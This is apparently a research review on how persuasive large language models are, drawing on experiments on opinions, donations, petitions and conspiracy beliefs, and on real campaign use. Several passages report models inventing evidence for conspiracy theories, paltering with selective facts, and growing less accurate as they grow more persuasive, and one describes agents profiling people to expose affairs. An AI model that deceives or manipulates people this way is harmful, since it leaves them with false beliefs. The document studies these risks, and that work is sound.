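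*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz with five other studies, covering 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons between AI and humans. Because the studies used different scales, it converts each result into Hedges' *g*, which is essentially the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). The average was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, AI would lead by half a point on average, and by a little over 2 points at the top of the interval.

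The average seems to be near zero because AI is more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others, rather than equally persuasive everywhere. About three quarters of the variation between results was more than chance would produce. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain it by the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. However, as they warn, an analysis with five predictors and only twelve results can fit almost any pattern. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

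The meta-analysis appeared in December 2025, but its search for studies ended in May. The newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message. It is good evidence that early language models were no better than people at writing persuasive text, but much weaker evidence about recent models in conversation.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

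*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in conversation, against much stronger human opposition. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

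In the first three experiments, participants rated a stance on British policy, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and rated the stance again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers told the AI persuaders to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. They recruited several kinds of human persuader and gave the better ones more money and time to prepare.

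| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, about £8 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice in a tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
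| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI conversations from the same experiment. The other leads use a pooled estimate for AI.)

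AI moved people by about 13 points, more than twice as far as a random layperson did. Skill and effort did help the humans. To find the selected laypeople, the researchers ran a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and took roughly the best tenth. These winners were about 50% more persuasive than the random group. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which policy stances to argue, and every other group had to argue the same ones. Even so, the debaters closed less than half of the gap between laypeople and AI.

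The debaters had a financial incentive to catch up with the AI. For each conversation, a persuader's bonus was £15 multiplied by their effect as a share of the AI's. A debater who matched the AI would have earned the full £15, but the debaters averaged about £8.50.

Group averages could hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 318 individual effects, counting coached debaters once before coaching and once after. The highest was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. The method pulls each estimate towards the person's group average, because a small number of conversations gives an imprecise measure of someone's ability. This makes outliers look less unusual than their raw results. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about sixteen would have been by chance if every human had been exactly as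 persuasive as the AI. An extraordinary human persuader may exist, but the researchers didn't find one in a tournament of more than a thousand people or in a group of debating champions.

AI also led on all ten policy issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who started out opposed. Of the participants who initially disagreed with the stance, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans. The lead may have been larger among opponents partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

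### Could people learn to match it?

Players of chess and other board games have improved by studying programs that beat them. The debaters who returned for the second experiment could study the AI in the same way, using a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said in their place at any point.

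After eight hours of coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may have helped a little or not at all. The AI's lead over the debaters in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. Eight hours is not much training for people with an average of nine years of competitive debating experience, and months of practice might do more. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

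### Persuading people to give money

People can move a slider from 50 to 63 without giving anything up, and those who change their answer don't always change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so their fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

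The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, compared with a control group that had a non-political chat. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more each.

The paper describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This is correct for these averages, but the ratio is uncertain. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be well above or below three. The difference between AI and the canvassers is more certain, at 14.7 pence with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

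The stakes were also very small. Participants in the experiment were giving away part of a pound they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's campaign for Save the Children brought in about £36 per donor, based on AppcoUK's own totals. The result shows that AI's lead extends beyond questionnaire answers to donations, but it doesn't show who would be better at persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account.

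### Paid volunteers, typing to strangers

The human persuaders worked under some conditions that suited the AI. Everything happened in text, which is normal for a chatbot but unusual for a canvasser raising money. Speaking might make people more persuasive, though perhaps not by much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video messages were only slightly more persuasive than written ones. Those studies tested messages and online conversations, so they don't show what would happen face to face, such as on a doorstep or in a negotiation.

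The chat software also slowed the humans down. It blocked copying and pasting, to stop anyone from passing off AI text as their own, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. People who sell or campaign by text usually have prepared answers to paste. Slowing the AI down removed its lead, so this restriction might matter quite a lot. It may be fairer to say that AI beats experts who have to write every message from scratch.

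Every persuader in the experiments was a stranger to the person they talked to. People start out trusting a friend or a doctor more than an unfamiliar debater or an AI, so AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows. The experiments also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

The listeners were volunteers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and earned about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to pay attention. People who would never sign up for such a study might respond differently, and unpaid users can leave after one message. Within the sample, AI's lead was fairly uniform. It was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined and was already present in participants' first session. In two of the experiments, more people dropped out of the human conversations than out of the AI ones, but the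 lead remained even under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

The AI's lead of 4.6 points over elite debaters was measured in timed, typed conversations between strangers. It could be larger or smaller in other settings, but none of this gives much reason to think that the humans would have won there.

### Conversations compared with political adverts

A campaign deciding how to spend its money will mostly compare a chatbot with an advert. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments run before national elections in three countries. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, then talked with an AI that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. Unlike the participants in the British experiments, they knew they were talking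 with an AI and, according to Nature Asia (2025), that it would try to persuade them.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the groups that met opposing AIs | Rough effect of each AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 5 points |

The last column is half the gap, which would be each AI's effect if the two were equally persuasive. It is the better figure to set beside the 13 points in the British experiments, though those concerned policies rather than candidates and used newer models. (The Canadian and Polish gaps are for AIs with the standard instructions; some participants met an AI with restrictions on how it could argue.)

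How much an AI can persuade people seems to depend heavily on the topic. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among people without an extreme view, support differed by 22.7 points between those who talked to an AI arguing for the measure and those who talked to one arguing against it. People who strongly opposed the measure moved 14.8 points towards it relative to a control group, though there were only 99 of them and the confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points. In the peer review file for the paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump, and to a lesser extent Kamala Harris, that a few more facts could make little difference.

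News coverage of the American experiment focused on comparing the AI with adverts. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the AI supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, four times the effect of video adverts from the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but "substantially bigger than what you would expect from traditional video ads". The researchers were more cautious in the peer review file, where they told a reviewer that the effects were "not that much larger than effects observed from traditional political advertisements", particularly in the United States.

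These statements can be reconciled by checking which people each figure covers. If 3.9 points is four times the effect of an average advert, the advert's effect is about 1 point. But 3.9 is the change among voters who favoured the other candidate, who had the most room to move, and according to Science in Poland it comes from conversations about policy issues. The AI supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters by a smaller 2.3 points. Averaged over all the American participants, each AI's effect was about 1.4 points. If the advert figure is also an average over everyone who watched, the AI's effect could be nearer one and a half times the advert's than four times. The comparison also combines studies of different people in different election years. A direct test would randomly assign people from the same population to a chatbot or an advert.

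AI conversations also take longer than adverts. The American ones lasted roughly six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), whereas a television advert typically lasts about thirty seconds and the viewer doesn't have to do anything. An AI conversation may well be more persuasive than an advert but less persuasive per minute of a voter's attention. An experiment with paid participants cannot show how many voters would choose to spend six minutes talking to an AI.

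In Canada and Poland, an effect of about 5 points per AI would be large by the standard of American adverts, but that comparison is not valid because Canadian or Polish adverts might also have larger effects than American ones. The safest conclusion is that a conversation with an AI moves willing participants at least somewhat further than a typical advert does, and that the "four times" figure should not be applied to voters in general.

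### How much remains months later

A campaign also needs its effect to last until polling day. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone from their experiments in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation.

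| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

About 14% of AI's persuasive effect remained at the follow-up, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect, but the remaining effects are so small and uncertain that the two shares might be equal. The evidence that some of AI's effect lasted is stronger, although the researchers registered a plan in advance only for the main experiments, not for the follow-up.

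The remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes, on subjects that people will have read and talked about many times since. A long-standing worry about experiments of this kind is that participants may only be telling researchers what they seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain that way. This is a good argument that some of the original 12.9 points was real persuasion, but not that all of it was. The other 11 points may have been opinions that people sincerely held for a few days or weeks, or partly politeness towards whoever was asking.

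The donation experiment had no detectable lasting effect on giving. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to give. Those who had talked with the AI gave about as much as those who had talked with a canvasser or had the neutral chat.

All these follow-ups measured what remained after very limited contact, whereas many people talk with an assistant every day. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade. They might also weaken it, as happened over ten quiz questions when Claude kept arguing for wrong answers. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question open. An effect that decays to 2 points after one conversation could settle far higher or lower after a hundred, so the answer makes a large difference to how much AI's immediate lead over people matters.

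## Why are AI systems persuasive?

An AI might out-argue people because of its size, its training, or the instructions it was given. It might also benefit from knowing about the listener, being able to reply, or producing a lot of information quickly. The cause affects who could use this ability. If only the largest models persuaded well, a few rich companies would control it, whereas anyone can write good instructions.

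### Changing one thing at a time

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested all six explanations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK, and compared the effects of changing the model, its training, its instructions or its knowledge of the participant. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

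| What changed | Persuasive effect before the change | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.1 points | 2.9 points |
| The same for GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
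| The same for commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

AI systems are clearly more persuasive in conversation than through a written message. The paper reports gains of 41% and 52%, although its own figures for GPT-4o imply 48%. But a nine-minute conversation presumably contains more than 200 words of argument, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of answering objections from the effect of saying more.

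Size helps less than one might expect. The researchers fitted a straight line to the persuasive effect against the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so each tenfold increase adds the same 1.59 points. For the leading models of early 2025, a hundredfold increase would give:

10.6 + 2 × 1.59 ≈ 13.8 points

Among commercial models, which developers post-train in their own undisclosed ways, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by more than the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

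The researchers tried two post-training methods to make AI more persuasive, using open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Training the models to imitate highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment added almost nothing. The other method used a reward model, a separate model that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

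With a reward model, a small version of Meta's Llama persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper's headline gain from post-training, up to 51%, is a best case. The average gain from the reward model was about 32% for open models and 6% for commercial ones. Even so, someone who can't afford a leading model could build a persuasive one.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, or arguing from the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and invites people to reflect on their own experience. Listeners may not believe that an AI empathises with them, so these methods may still work well when people use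 them.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Personal data added little to persuasion, which is surprising given how much people worry about microtargeting, the practice of fitting political messages to individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's opinion and reasons for it. They also trained models on data that included age, gender, party and other facts, and had a reward model use all of this to choose replies. No method added more than one point.

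*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation a decisive factor, citing GPT-4's success in debates with people when it had their personal data. But that result compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so it can't separate the effect of the data from the difference between GPT-4 and a person. Other results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals personalised to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

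Personal data can make an AI more persuasive only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose that argument A moves half the public by 12 points and the other half by 6, and that argument B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves them by 9 points on average, and matching arguments to people moves them by 12. But if A moves everyone by 10 points and B moves everyone by 8, A is always the better choice and personal data doesn't help. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as evidence that people's responses are closer to the second case. Another possible reason that personal data adds little is that an AI without it can still respond to a listener's objections.

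Age and party also reveal fairly little about a person. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that some researchers argue personalisation needs richer characteristics, such as personality traits. AI systems may not have to ask users for these. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews evidence that models can infer sensitive attributes from what users write and the images they share. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested how well models infer hidden personal facts, and its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists such inference among the abilities AISI has demonstrated.

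An agent can also look people up. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built one that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. It matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers estimated how long a person would have taken to produce them, and the median estimate was 30 hours. One dossier exposed an affair by showing that two relationships overlapped. For another, the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which contained the house number and the street's initials.

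None of these studies shows whether inferred facts make an AI more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people using personalised models over time, but instructed the models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate. Knowing about someone's affair would probably not help an AI argue for a ban on petrol cars, but it could be far more useful for playing on that person's guilt or threatening to expose them. Experiments on policy opinions don't measure these uses.

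### The volume of information

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation (claim density). Across the eight sets of instructions they compared, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Olejnik's *Weaponising AI* (2026) concludes that political actors can shape attitudes without psychological profiles, by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information.

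The experiments with champion debaters, described in the previous section, tested this explanation more directly. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and slowed its replies to 92 seconds. This reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

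The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unconstrained one. On a 100-point scale, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned were each about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation were lower by about half as much, which suggests that the constraint mainly reduced the information the AI could convey.

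Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the constrained or unconstrained AI, this is good evidence that speed and length together cause the AI's lead. It doesn't show which of the two matters, or that the number of claims matters. The constraints could also have made the AI less persuasive because shorter messages have less room for explanation and slower ones give people more time to think of objections. A cleaner test would keep length and speed fixed and vary only the number of claims.

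The evidence on claims themselves is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density had an R² of 0.89 with persuasive effect, meaning that a fitted line accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. This figure doesn't apply to individuals, because averaging over a group removes most of the variation between people. The groups also differed in many other ways. Debaters, for example, made more claims than laypeople and may also have chosen better ones.

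Still, length and confident language look like weaker explanations. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers included both in one analysis, so padding alone doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead. Once they accounted for the number of claims, they detected no remaining difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Confident language didn't explain the lead either, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans.

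The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, with an R² of 0.75. With only 13 groups, the difference between 0.89 and 0.75 is weak evidence, but it fits another finding from the same experiments. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which suggests that a claim doesn't have to be true to help persuade people.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. The data can't show which explanation is right, but only the third would mean the AI was exploiting a mental shortcut.

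If volume is the cause, slowing AI down should make it less persuasive. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* presents this as a measure that AI companies and regulators could adopt, but it would presumably also make AI assistants worse at explaining things like tax forms.

### More persuasive and less accurate

In Hackenburg and colleagues' levers study, 81% of the AI's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. The share was lower under most of the conditions that made models more persuasive. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information reduced its accuracy from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one. Choosing replies with a reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Among models with the same post-training, however, larger ones were both more persuasive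 and more accurate.

To estimate how persuasive AI could be made, the researchers calculated the combined effect of the best model, training, instructions and personal data. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations using this combination contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions.

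The evidence suggests that AI's persuasiveness does not come from lying. When researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, although this was not a strong test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using worse ones. The inaccuracy would then be a by-product of supplying many facts, but listeners would still end up with false beliefs.

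### Changing minds and getting people to act

All these results concern opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same methods also change what people do. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, an AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or pig welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

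The AI raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus on average. These are large effects for conversations of about seven minutes, though participants were paid to talk and signing a petition is easy.

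The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, an AI instructed to give information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other instructions, but it did no better at getting signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the AI did | Increase in signing |
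| --- | --- | --- |
| All combined | Chose freely among the other strategies | 23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Commitment escalation | Led the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 points |
| Information about the issue | Gave facts and expert findings | 16.2 points |

The other four strategies fell between the top and bottom rows. Information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still worked. How much participants felt they had learned was closely related to how much their opinions changed, but not to whether they signed.

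The effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated in both experiments, but the comparison covered only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The poor ranking of information is probably better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

A plausible reason is that the two effects involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Someone who already agrees that pigs suffer on farms may just need a reason to sign now, which planning and pledges provide, rather than another fact about pigs. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. An organisation that wants signatures, votes or donations may therefore get more from an AI that motivates its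 supporters than from one that changes opinions.

### Is persuasion by facts benign?

If AI changes opinions mainly with facts, it seems less sinister than propaganda that plays on fear or group loyalty. Arguing with facts looks like rational persuasion because listeners can check the facts and reject them. It is also encouraging that facts change people's minds at all, since some theories of political reasoning hold that people defend their own side whatever the evidence.

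Conspiracy theories seem like a good test of whether AI can persuade people with evidence, because believers have a reputation for ignoring it. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to emerging theories.

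These studies used AI to argue for conclusions that were very probably true. If facts persuade because people recognise good evidence, it should be harder for an AI to persuade people of false conclusions, which have less good evidence behind them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

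| AI persuader | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

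In experiments where GPT-4o had no instruction to be accurate, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. Participants even rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

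Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments removed most of the harm but little of the benefit. The share of its claims in favour of the theories that were explicitly false fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of conversations, it did not argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

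The truth had other advantages too. With the safeguards removed, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when GPT-4o argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Arguments against the theories also had a much larger effect on what participants said they would share on social media. When an AI corrected the false claims straight after the conversation, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The participant whose belief had reached 99% finished at 10%. Few people who are misled outside an experiment will be corrected so quickly.

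Even the accurate version of GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It could select suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A storage assistant deceives in the same way when it compares prices correctly but leaves out the free plan.

Fact-dense persuasion therefore seems better than an appeal to fear, but it isn't reliably rational. A listener can reject a claim only if they can judge it, and 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation leave about 23 seconds for each. Checking every claim would expose the made-up ones, but not that the assistant never mentioned the free plan.

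## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

The people who talked with an AI in the experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, but political campaigns and foreign governments have to find people willing to listen. Both were using language models on the public well before the American midterm elections of November 2026, so there is now some evidence of how well this worked.

Sceptics think AI persuasion has fared badly outside experiments. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that the results haven't carried over to politics or social media at all. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention, read long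 messages and trust the AI as a source by default. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up don't hold their beliefs very strongly, although an AI moved even strong opponents of the Massachusetts drug measure. Another obstacle in elections is that the other side responds, whereas experiments usually measure opinions before anyone can.

### What happens when an AI texts a stranger

Text-message canvassing is the closest campaigns have come to repeating the experiments, because voters can object and the AI can reply. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns give the model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The AI records what voters care about and, in some campaigns, tries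 to change their minds.

Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters, that gives:

100,000 × 1.7% = 1,700 replies

1,700 × 10% to 20% = 170 to 340 long conversations

So at most about one voter in 300 received anything like the experimental treatment. The true share may be lower, since an hour of texting can consist of a few short messages with long gaps between them.

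Other campaigns had similar results. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Taylor won by a margin too large for 10,000 replies to explain.

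Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave NPR more favourable figures. It said that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. These totals are consistent with its percentages if the firm counts only exchanges of ten or more texts as conversations, because the percentages imply 12,500 to 50,000 of those.

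When a campaign texts a very large number of voters, even a small share of them can be a lot of people. Futurism's *Based Voters* reports that in the American election experiment, the AI supporting Kamala Harris changed the vote of one participant in 21, and the AI supporting Donald Trump changed one in 35. If a texting AI did about as well, changing one vote in every 25 long conversations, it would gain 7 to 14 votes per 100,000 voters texted. At that rate, Vector Political's conversations would have changed 800 to 1,200 votes across all its clients. That could decide a very close local race if the effect lasted until polling day, but not much else.

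One reason so few people reply is that they don't trust the sender. A voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day told NPR that she would have no idea who was behind an AI, even if it claimed to be giving her good information. Phone calls have done no better. The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) describes a company that made hundreds of thousands of AI calls for about a dozen campaigns. Most people who received calls from one of those campaigns hung up within seconds.

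These failures may be due more to the use of texts and phone calls than to AI. Ordinary campaign texts also have little effect on turnout, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". A fairer test of the AI would compare it with human volunteers texting the same kinds of voters.

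### The price of a persuaded voter

AI's low cost might make up for a low response rate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading a voter with a language model costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. (Simon quotes the upper figure as $75, from the published version.) The estimate comes from simulations that use real-world figures and includes the cost of getting people to see or hear the message.

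An estimate of this kind depends on two quantities:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one conversation ÷ share of conversations that change a vote

If one conversation in 25 changes a vote, a campaign willing to pay $48 to $75 per changed vote can spend about $2 to $3 on each conversation. The texting campaign above had 170 to 340 long conversations per 100,000 voters, so it could spend roughly $330 to $1,020 on them, or a third of a cent to one cent per voter. The texts alone would probably cost more than that. Shorter exchanges may persuade some people too, which would improve these figures. Still, AI is good value only for a campaign that has a cheaper way of starting conversations than texting strangers.

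Winning a million votes would also probably cost a campaign more than the estimated $48 each, because it would reach the easiest people first and then have to spend more on each further conversation. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots probably don't pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies today, because exposing people to them on a large scale is hard. They expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

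### Adverts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns also spent $187 million promoting AI-made adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts. The increase is so large partly because campaigns spent so little in 2024, which these figures imply was less than about $62,000. Total spending on adverts had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-made ones accounted for less than 3%.

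Republicans then lost heavily. The common verdict is the headline of an NPR report by Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in adverts. Tadepalli considers the opinion polls even stronger evidence. If AI messages had changed many minds, the side that used them most should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

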